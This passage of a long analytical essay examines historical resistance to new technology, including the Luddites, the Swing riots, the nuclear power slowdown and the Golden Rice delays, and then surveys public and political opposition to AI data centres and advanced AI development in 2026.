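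Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rulers of nineteenth-century Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industry because they feared losing power. Under Tsar Nicholas I (1825–1855), Russia built only one railway line, because the state feared that industry would gather revolutionary workers in the cities. By 1860 its industrial output per head was an eighth of Britain's. British landowners, whose hold on power was more secure, let industry grow even though it hurt land values. Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative. A theory that infers how secure rulers felt from what they did can explain almost anything, and their sense of security is hard to measure any other way.

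### The Luddites

By 1800 the British government mostly sided with the innovators. Parliament had banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, in 1551, and the authorities enforced the ban until late in the eighteenth century. Parliament repealed the ban in 1809, after both sides had lobbied hard.

The Luddites, who named themselves after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, began breaking machines two years later. In Nottinghamshire they attacked stocking frames, which knitters had used for more than two centuries. They objected to how employers used the frames. Employers were making cheap stockings out of pieces cut from wide cloth, hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and cutting piece rates. The knitters wanted agreed rates and an end to these practices. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked gig mills and shearing frames, which did replace them, and in Lancashire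 crowds attacked power looms. Mokyr describes the movement as only partly inspired by dislike of new machinery.

The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the disturbed counties. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay rates for a while, but the machines kept spreading. The number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817, according to contemporary figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. The Luddites may have delayed machines in particular towns, but these totals make a national slowdown unlikely.

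### The Swing riots

Farm labourers had more success against the threshing machine. Threshing separates grain from its husk, and doing it by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. From 1830 to 1832 there were more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. Farmers received threatening letters signed by a fictitious "Captain Swing". Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

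Historians had long blamed threshing machines for the riots, along with enclosure, poor relief and a bad harvest, but nobody had shown how much each contributed. To test the machines' role, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines. Some came from manufacturers listing their customers, and others offered farms for sale or rent. They added the machines listed in agricultural surveys and compared the machines' locations with riots in 9,674 parishes.

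Riots occurred in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of parishes with at least one. After Caprettini and Voth allowed for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other differences, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 additional riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

This correlation could mislead because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or because something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, meaning a factor that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines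 as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer than half as many riots. If clay affected riots only through the machines, these differences imply about 6.5 extra riots for every recorded machine.

That number is surprisingly high, given that parishes averaged less than a third of a riot each, and much of it probably reflects missing data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If advertisements captured about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine in use. This correction is rough, but the result is more believable and still large.

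The method also requires that people in wheat districts had no other reason to riot in 1830. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil had made no significant difference to unrest in earlier decades, and that clay parishes were similar to others in population density, spending on poor relief and the share of people in farm work. This is fairly good evidence, though it can't rule out a shock that hit wheat growers specifically in 1830, such as the poor harvest.

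The link between machines and riots was weaker where other jobs were nearby. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing centre, it was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where enclosure had turned common land into private property, and labourers had lost the income from cows or sheep they often kept there. The soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time, so both results are only correlations, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

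### Whether the riots slowed mechanisation

The historian Eric Hobsbawm wrote in 1952 that after the riots the threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), the working-paper version of the Swing study, found in its October 2019 revision that a parish at an average distance from the machine-breaking, about 32 kilometres, adopted 42 per cent more threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853 than a parish where it happened. The more distant parish also had a third more inventors with patents in the ten years after the riots. The abstract concluded that adoption and patenting had slowed "for decades".

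Caprettini and Voth left this finding out of the abstract and main text of the published version (2020) and did not explain why. They may have needed the space, but the result deserves less confidence than the ones they published.

The patent data end in 1843, so "decades" is accurate only for the machines. The patent comparison also leaves out parishes near the manufacturing centres, where inventors registered about three-quarters of all patents. And if a parish 30 kilometres from a riot had more inventors, some of them may have moved there because of the riot, in which case the country as a whole lost less than the affected parishes did.

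### Whether resistance made technology better for workers

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both economists at MIT, see more value in resistance than the account so far, in which it protects a few people at the expense of everyone else. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that a technology can usually develop in more than one direction, and that organised workers have helped to push it towards uses that shared the gains. In a later paper, they argue that workers benefit only if the technology creates new tasks or enough hiring elsewhere, and if workers have enough power to claim a share.

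Opponents of one machine sometimes want a different machine. In 1780 cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee that the new patent machines mostly belonged to the rich. They preferred jennies, small spinning machines that poor families could use at home. Mokyr distinguishes this kind of resistance from defence of the old ways. He also grants that some inventions deserved to fail. Asbestos and leaded paint probably did more harm than good, and stronger opposition might have prevented some of that harm.

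The history of the cotton industry supports half of Acemoglu and Johnson's argument. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. After riots in 1779, spinners made no more attempts to stop the machines, because cheap yarn created plenty of well-paid work in hand weaving. When the power loom arrived, the weavers had no comparable trade to move into. Their average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and what it could buy fell by more than half. Few of them could vote, and the law forbade them to bargain collectively.

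The power loom probably doesn't explain all of this fall in pay. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, and the number of weavers had been rising for decades. Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers probably pushed down pay as well. If so, stopping the power loom would have helped the weavers less than they hoped.

The cotton industry offers no example of resistance changing the direction of a technology. The spinners did not get an industry built on jennies, and the weavers lost. The Swing rioters did better, since many farmers agreed to a minimum wage and fewer threshing machines may have come back. But that kept hand threshing going rather than producing a better machine. Voth and Caprettini counted inventors without asking whether their inventions helped labourers or replaced them, so we can't tell from the patent figures whether resistance changed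 the kind of machines people invented.

The second half of the nineteenth century is a better test, because British workers were then gaining both unions and votes. Acemoglu and Johnson note that new tasks became widespread and prosperity reached more people after about 1850. Mokyr finds that unions in the same period obstructed new techniques in shoemaking, shipbuilding, cotton spinning and printing. He thinks this resistance was an important factor in Britain's loss of technological leadership, though he doesn't claim it was the main cause. Both accounts could be right, since workers may have won a larger share of an economy that grew more slowly than it could have.

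Average real wages probably began to rise in the 1830s, but most working men could not vote until 1867 or later, which is a problem for the view that workers gained power before their wages rose. Rising demand for labour seems a more likely cause of the first gains, with unions and votes mattering more afterwards. Acemoglu and Johnson make a strong case that workers without power can wait a generation or more to benefit from a machine, but the evidence that resistance leads to better machines is much weaker.

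### When resistance succeeded and when rivals defeated it

Opponents kept a machine out longest when the law banned it everywhere competitors might have used it. The ban on gig mills applied throughout England and lasted more than two centuries. Nuremberg's council could punish anyone in the city who sold the new lathe, but not a coppersmith in another town.

The Swing labourers had no law on their side, but they had other advantages. The threshing machines they attacked stood in isolated barns that soldiers could not guard. A farmer who went back to hand threshing also lost less than one might expect, because tariffs kept out much foreign grain and his parish had to support men put out of work by machines, partly at his expense. This may be why the labourers succeeded where the handloom weavers, who also rioted, did not. A cotton manufacturer who gave up power looms had to compete with manufacturers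 in the next town who had kept theirs.

Workers who kept new machines out of one place could still lose their industry to competitors elsewhere. In the west of England, woollen workers organised well enough to hold back new machinery, and according to Mokyr the region's industry lost out and declined. The same thing happened between countries. French armourers resisted Honoré Blanc's attempts to make muskets from interchangeable parts, a method that later became famous as the "American System". Barthélemy Thimonnier's sewing machine also met resistance in France, and the sewing machine then transformed clothes-making in the United States. A town that turns away a data centre today may likewise only send it somewhere else.

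A government can protect resisters from foreign competition by restricting imports. Britain's commitment to free trade after 1850 limited how much its unions and complacent employers could obstruct new machines. Canada, by contrast, kept out cheap Chinese electric cars with a 100 per cent tariff. It has since agreed to admit up to 49,000 a year at a tariff of 6.1 per cent, as Research Money reports.

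Tariffs cannot protect a country from a foreign army. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, the new tsar, Alexander II, began building railways on a large scale. Japan's Tokugawa rulers had restricted foreign trade and, according to Mokyr, eliminated muskets to keep a monopoly on violence. Their policy worked as long as no better-armed country threatened them. American warships arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised.

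## What stalled technologies have cost: nuclear power and Golden Rice

Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops have had more lasting success than most machine-breakers. To estimate the resulting losses, researchers project how the technology would have spread without the opposition, compare that with its actual spread, and convert the difference into lives or money. The results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

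### The cost of the nuclear slowdown

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Over the previous 15 years, about 20 new reactors a year had come online worldwide. Five years after the accident, the average had fallen to four a year, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper, put a number on the damage. They took the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and compared the yearly growth in working reactors before and after the accident. The average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year afterwards. If growth would otherwise have continued at its earlier rate, the shortfall is:

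0.301 reactors × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389 reactors

They then used satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020 to see what happened to the air over the nearest city when a plant opened. Outside China, haze fell by about a fifth. They converted the haze into fine particles and the particles into life expectancy, using the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, and combined the result with population maps. Each plant came out as saving 816,058 years of life:

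389 × 816,058 ≈ 317.4 million life years

The paper puts the total at 318 million and gives separate figures of 141 million for the United States (173 missing reactors) and 33 million for Britain (40 missing reactors). Makarin and colleagues warn against taking these numbers literally and offer them only to show that the loss was probably large.

### Testing the 318 million

The multiplication is correct, but the units don't match. The 389 are reactors, while the 816,058 life years are per plant, and many plants have two or more reactors. The number of missing reactors is also very uncertain. The table shows the total under other assumptions. The confidence interval is a rough calculation from the paper's standard error, and every row except the second assumes one reactor per plant.

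| Assumption | Missing reactors | Life years lost, millions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 389 | 317 |
| Two reactors to a plant | 389 | 159 |
| Low end of the 95 per cent confidence interval | 67 | 55 |
| High end of the same interval | 711 | 580 |
| Allowing for countries' income per head | 882 | 720 |

All of these figures extrapolate a trend over 38 years, which is risky for electricity. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have covered average consumption that year, according to Scientific American.

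The total also includes years of life that have not yet been lost. A gain in life expectancy assumes that a person breathes cleaner air for a whole lifetime. If the number of missing reactors grew steadily, the average one has been missing for 19 years, about a quarter of a lifetime, so only about a quarter of the loss would have happened by now.

The air-pollution estimate also looks high. A 2010 study by the US National Research Council found that if coal plants had replaced all 104 American reactors in 2005, the extra pollution would have caused thousands of premature deaths a year. Suppose "thousands" means 5,000, and each death shortens a life by ten years. Each reactor then saves about 480 life years annually, and a plant with two reactors would need about 850 years to save 816,058. The worldwide figure could be much higher than 480, because American coal plants may be cleaner than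 the world average and have fewer people living downwind, but it is hard to see how it could be high enough to support the estimate.

Much also depends on which fuel the missing reactors would have replaced. Makarin and colleagues measured how much the air improved when real plants opened, rather than assuming that nuclear power replaced coal. But the rich democracies have opened very few plants since 2000, so the measurement probably comes mostly from other countries, while the missing reactors are almost all in democracies. When a large American nuclear plant closed in 2012, natural gas plants replaced its output, and gas produces far fewer particles than coal. The choice of fuel matters for the climate too. The *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, estimates that nuclear power has avoided 97.2 billion tonnes of carbon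 dioxide since 1970 if coal was the alternative, but only 43.6 billion if it was gas.

Multiplying 389 missing reactors by an average absence of 19 years and 480 life years lost per reactor per year gives a deliberately low estimate of about 3.5 million life years, roughly a ninetieth of the published total. For comparison, Chernobyl's radiation will probably cause tens of thousands of cancers across Europe over 80 years. If there were 50,000, all were fatal, and each shortened a life by 15 years, the loss would be 750,000 life years.

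The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the Chicago index is on the high side, but in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* he concludes that Chernobyl killed far more people by stopping reactors than by its direct effects. This holds even on the low estimate, if Chernobyl did stop the reactors.

Having fewer reactors should have reduced accidents, although Makarin and colleagues could not measure this benefit. Utilities that weren't building new reactors may have partly offset it by keeping old ones running for longer. After Chernobyl, the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to those elsewhere, and records of past incidents suggest that older reactors and older designs are more dangerous.

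### Orders fell before Chernobyl

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. By then a plant took about twelve years to build, so utilities had to order a reactor by about 1978 for it to open in 1990. The American fleet would therefore have stopped growing around 1990 even without the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The accident may have prevented a later recovery, but it can't have caused most of the immediate halt.

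Some people blame an earlier accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which released a small amount of radiation. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, compared the United States with a weighted mixture of other countries and concluded that it would have had about 200 more reactors without the accident. They estimated the toll at 2.3 million premature deaths. Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl. These must be largely the same reactors, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong about the cause.

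Economics may explain the stall in reactor building better than fear does. Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman, who study energy costs, found that about 40 per cent of all reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities also cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* gives several reasons. Demand for electricity had been growing at about 7 per cent a year, but growth fell to about 3 per cent after the oil shocks. Utilities like to keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires, and by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. Interest rates then reached about 20 per cent, which is ruinous for a project that spends billions before it earns anything.

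Poberejsky and Gex reply that the worst came after Three Mile Island. Utilities gave up on 32 half-built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Utilities don't abandon half-built reactors lightly, so the accident probably made things worse. But the high interest rates and surplus capacity came at the same time, and we can't tell from the cancellations alone which mattered more. Either way, the industry was in deep trouble before Chernobyl. Lanouette's essay *Atomic Energy 1945-1985*, apparently written in 1985, lists plants abandoned over the previous year in Indiana, Ohio, Texas and Washington state.

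### Why reactors became so expensive

Construction costs were rising too. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reports that they rose by 190 per cent over the period among the 48 American reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before Three Mile Island. Devanney, in *The anti-nukes scuppered nuclear*, argues that rising costs had killed the American industry by the mid-1970s, before the protest movement became significant.

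Opponents of nuclear power may have contributed to its high costs, since public fear can lead to stricter rules, and stricter rules can make reactors more expensive. The number of official guides on how to build a reactor grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often changed the rules while a plant was under construction, so workers had to tear out and redo finished work. New regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176 per cent, according to a 1980 study cited in the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023).

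Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, estimated a much smaller share. They found that costs across 107 American plants more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas most technologies get cheaper with practice. To find out why, they examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. About 30 per cent of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017 came from safety staff and procedures interrupting the work. The rest came from redesigns and from falling productivity for other reasons, such as crews waiting for tools and materials.

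The two results conflict less than they seem to. The study by Eash-Gates and colleagues begins in 1976, just after the burst of regulation that the 1980 study measured. It also covers direct spending on a structure that made up only 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's cost, and some of the redesigns were partly for safety. So thirty per cent is probably too low for the whole period, though nobody has a reliable figure to replace it.

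Ted Nordhaus, who founded the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, argues that reactor costs jumped twice, each time after a change in the rules. In 1971 the Calvert Cliffs court ruling applied a new environmental law to reactors, and licensing stopped for two years. Reactors finished under the new rules cost about 25 per cent more. The second jump followed Three Mile Island. In the institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, he reports that reactors under construction at the time had a median final cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

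Experience abroad shows that reactors don't have to get more expensive. Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises data on 349 reactors in seven countries, in which American costs rose unusually fast and South Korean costs fell. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that these figures leave out interest, which matters a great deal when construction takes many years. South Korea's figures also come from the utility, without an independent audit. More recently, researchers at Harvard and three other American universities compiled costs for individual plants in China and found that costs had fallen, which they attribute to standard designs, Chinese-made components and coordinated policy, according to Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025).

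Opponents are also not to blame for every rule. Engineers had not considered earthquakes in their reactor designs until a company proposed building near California's San Andreas fault, and a country with no anti-nuclear movement would still have wanted earthquake rules. Regulation probably explains much of the rise in American costs, and opposition explains some of the regulation, but slower demand and high interest rates would have ended the boom of the early 1970s anyway. Opponents are therefore responsible for much less than the full 318 million lost life years, at least in the United States.

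### What the fossil-fuel industry did

Nuclear power threatened coal companies and miners much as the power loom had threatened weavers. Makarin and colleagues looked for signs that these groups took advantage of Chernobyl. They identified 381 American fossil-fuel firms that had given money to politicians and compared their donations with those of other firms. The fossil-fuel firms' donations rose relative to the others' by about 40 per cent in the 1986 election cycle, and by about 145 per cent after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The 1986 increase is only weakly statistically significant, and it came from more firms giving rather than from larger gifts.

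After Chernobyl, members of Congress also cast more anti-nuclear votes when they had received more fossil-fuel money, which had not been true before. The pattern was strongest on close votes and on bills that directly affected nuclear investment. The money may have changed votes, or companies may have given to members who were already changing their minds.

Newspapers that depended more on fossil-fuel advertising also became more hostile to nuclear power. A paper with twice the share of such advertising published about 20 per cent more anti-nuclear articles after the accident, although fossil-fuel companies hadn't bought any extra space. In Britain, MPs sponsored by mining unions each gave about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month, six times the average for all MPs. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the miners' MPs did not start speaking more about health or clean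 air, so general concern for safety seems an unlikely explanation.

This is good evidence that fossil-fuel interests fought nuclear power harder after Chernobyl, but weaker evidence that they stopped any reactors. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, found that nuclear growth slowed more in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. But countries with plenty of cheap coal also need reactors less, which could explain the difference.

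Voters also had their own reasons to oppose nuclear power. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that Swedes in districts where more radioactive caesium fell were more likely to vote for the Green Party, even after allowing for earlier views on nuclear power. Coal companies had no control over where the fallout landed, so their influence is unlikely to explain this pattern.

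### Germany's closures and the nuclear revival

Germany's closures are a cleaner test than the reactors that were never built, because the German plants already existed. Three days after Fukushima, the German government cancelled plans to let its reactors run longer, and within months it had promised to close them all by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), whose results Makarin and colleagues summarise, studied the closure of the first half of the reactors. German power companies burned more fossil fuel to make up the difference, and local air pollution rose. The cost to society was between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, or roughly €35 to €100 per resident.

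Nuclear power is recovering in some respects. The world's reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 9 per cent of all electricity, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. But total capacity stayed at 420 gigawatts because closures offset new plants. Construction began on ten reactors that year, nine in China and one in Russia, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The World Nuclear Association counts a second Russian start. The association's target of tripling capacity by 2050 would eventually require building at about six times the current rate.

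AI data centres' demand for electricity is helping nuclear power in the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have each signed at least one nuclear deal in 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Nuclear Energy and Why Is It Making a Comeback*. Owners are also restarting plants they had closed as unprofitable. Carter and Larsen (2025), in *Nuclear Energy Renaissance*, regard the restarts as an early sign of a revival, but think a real one needs much more.

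Over the past 20 years, China has gained about 50 reactors and the rest of the world has lost about 50, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, which is critical of nuclear power. The West lost decades of construction, and China took the lead in the industry.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Too little vitamin A can blind or kill young children, especially in poor families that eat little besides rice. Greenpeace and some farmers' groups oppose the crop, along with other genetically modified food.

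The best-known estimate of the harm from the delay is in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), where the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India alone had lost at least 1.4 million life years over about a decade. Their method is the same as for nuclear power and has the same weakness, because they treated the rice as ready for use from about 2000.

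The version of Golden Rice that scientists announced in 2000 contained too little beta-carotene to do much good, and a version with up to 23 times as much followed only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that farmers would want to grow. The researchers Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover concluded in 2016 that activists were not the main cause of the delay, because the rice had still not done well enough in Philippine test plots. Strict rules for field trials may also have slowed the breeding, so the effects of regulation and of breeding problems are hard to separate completely. But the difficulty of breeding the rice probably accounts for much of the 1.4 million.

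Opponents are easier to hold responsible for what happened after 2021. In July of that year the Philippine government allowed farmers to grow Golden Rice commercially. ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* notes that regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had also approved it. In October 2022 Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, petitioned the Supreme Court, which passed the case to the Court of Appeals. On 17 April 2024 the appeals court revoked the permits for Golden Rice and for an insect-resistant eggplant. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their effects, as the journalist Jane Bautista reported, but no new food could meet that standard if a court applied it strictly.

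In *766 more national scientists, academicians and top scientists*, the country's national academy of science, NAST PHL, protested that the court was delaying innovations that were already overdue. The appeals court modified its decision that August but still barred commercial planting. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), which had developed the local version, says it then asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling and suspend it in the meantime. In a partial precedent, the Supreme Court once withdrew its ruling against field trials of the eggplant, but only because the trials had finished and the permits had expired, according to PhilRice's *SC reverses ruling on Bt ‘talong’ tests*.

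### Lessons for AI

The nuclear case shows how quickly one frightening accident can change policy, and how readily a threatened industry will use the accident to its advantage. A serious AI accident could have similar effects. Both cases also suggest three questions for checking any future claim that opponents of AI have caused a certain number of deaths: was the technology ready, would anyone have paid for it, and what did people use instead?

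The larger difficulty in comparing these cases with AI is that researchers knew fairly well what reactors and rice could do, whereas nobody can yet measure the benefits of a superintelligence or look up how often one goes wrong. The world had 363 working reactors before Chernobyl, researchers could measure the air around power plants, and food regulators could test the rice.

The worst possible outcome of AI is also far worse than that of nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues left the risk of further meltdowns out of their total, but even another Chernobyl would not have changed it much. A similar omission for AI could reverse the conclusion about whether delay does more harm than good. If about 8 billion people have 40 years left on average, a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 320 million life years, about as many as the published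 estimate of life years lost to the nuclear slowdown. Delay might not lower that chance at all, and the history of reactors is a poor guide to whether it would, because new reactors are usually safer than the ones they replace, while new AI models are usually more capable, which can make them more dangerous.

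## Public opposition to AI and how much it has slowed or moved

AI models are trained and run in data centres, warehouses of computers that, like nuclear reactors, need land, water, electricity and a permit. Data centres have therefore become the main target of opposition in the United States. It is easy to show that people dislike them but much harder to show how much this has slowed AI, partly because the best-known count of affected projects combines those that opponents stopped with those they only delayed.

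### Who objects and why

Many people object to data centres because of their effects on neighbours. When Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, knocks on doors, people bring up utility bills and data centres "almost every time", according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Others complain about noise, water use and air pollution. In Memphis, Black-led groups fought the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. Many activists see data centres as the latest dirty industry to move near Black communities.

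Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) dismisses fears about data centers' water and energy use as disproven. That may be fair for national totals, but neighbours care about their local water supply. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that one project used 29 million gallons over 15 months, and that residents found out only when their water pressure fell.

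Jobs give some people a reason to support AI development and others a reason to oppose it. Labour unions have generally been friendlier to data centres than the public has, because construction pays well. But teachers' unions help to fund Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group that also has support from employees of AI companies. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) classes the group among the "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself.

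Politicians have taken up the wider fears too. Ben McAdams, a Democrat from Utah, said AI might cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own product could cause human extinction.

Opponents' motives determine what would end their opposition. If they object to higher electricity bills, a company can pay for the power lines it needs, as Virginia now requires. The utility Entergy says Meta's payments for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. The neighbours of a data centre are also easy to identify, which removes one of the obstacles to compensation that Mokyr describes. Cheaper electricity would not reassure someone who fears extinction from AI, and that person should object just as strongly to a data centre in another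 country.

### What the polls measure

When Gallup first asked about data centres, in March 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area and 48 per cent were strongly opposed, Jeffrey Jones reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). In a Fox News poll, 70 per cent of voters opposed "the building of a data center in your area" to support AI, according to Black Engineer's *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show*. Opponents mostly gave environmental reasons, including energy and water use, while supporters mentioned jobs and tax revenue.

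Opposition to local data centres has grown quickly. The news organisation Heatmap found that the share of respondents strongly opposed to a data centre nearby rose from 24 per cent in August 2025 to 37 per cent in February 2026, 54 per cent in May and 61 per cent in August. Total support fell from 43 to 15 per cent over the year. Gallup's March figure for strong opposition falls between Heatmap's figures for February and May, so the trend is probably real. Opponents outnumbered supporters in both parties in the August 2026 poll, by 43 percentage points among Republicans and 75 among Democrats, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

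*Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (Cawley, 2026) reports a September New York Times/Siena poll in which 61 per cent opposed new data centres and 34 per cent supported them. Such polls are weak evidence of how many people want AI itself to stop, since someone can use a chatbot every day and still not want a data centre next door. But when NBC's exit poll asked a broader question on election day in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Those voters may have had different harms in mind, such as the effect of chatbots on children, job losses or the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about.

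NBC also found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local contests. Both can be true, because a lifelong Democrat may call the issue crucial and still vote as she always has.

### Ballot measures and moratoria

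On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states chose new limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimates that companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

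Most of these measures are narrower than a ban. At least six places voted to prohibit data centres, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), though the headline wrongly suggests that whole states did so. Many of the other measures restrict only projects above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, and some last 180 days. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects projects already approved.

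One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. It would still have allowed the project that lowered its neighbours' water pressure, because that project used about 64,000 gallons a day on average.

In Janesville, Wisconsin, a ballot measure gave voters a veto over large projects on a former General Motors site, where a developer had proposed an 800-megawatt data-centre campus at a cost of about $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Residents could still approve the campus. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, went further in June, when 86 per cent of voters supported a permanent ban on data centres. The developer there had withdrawn in March.

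State governments can affect far more capacity than towns can. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on new permits for large data centres, covering those of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. More than 12 gigawatts of large projects, not all of them data centres, were waiting to connect to the state's grid, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected investment at $10 billion. But Associated Press' *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) notes that New York had not attracted the very largest data centres. The industry therefore lost less than it would have in Virginia or Texas.

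In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, paused approvals for data centres until regulators had audited their use of power and water. The operator of the main Texas grid was tracking requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record demand, and about 90 per cent of the new requests came from data centres, according to WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). The pause did not block all of this capacity, since the grid could not have supplied most of it anyway. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) gives a more useful figure of about 300 large data centres that might face delays. Abbott then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants an immediate moratorium.

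Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centres until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that was struggling after its mill closed. She agreed that a moratorium would be appropriate in general, given their effects elsewhere.

### The lawsuit and the encyclical

Some opponents want to restrain AI itself. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

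A judge may hesitate to halt an industry under a law about business practices. If a judge did order a halt, the companies could not escape it by building elsewhere in the country, as they can when a town blocks them. But the order would bind only the companies in the case, so Chinese laboratories and other American ones could continue.

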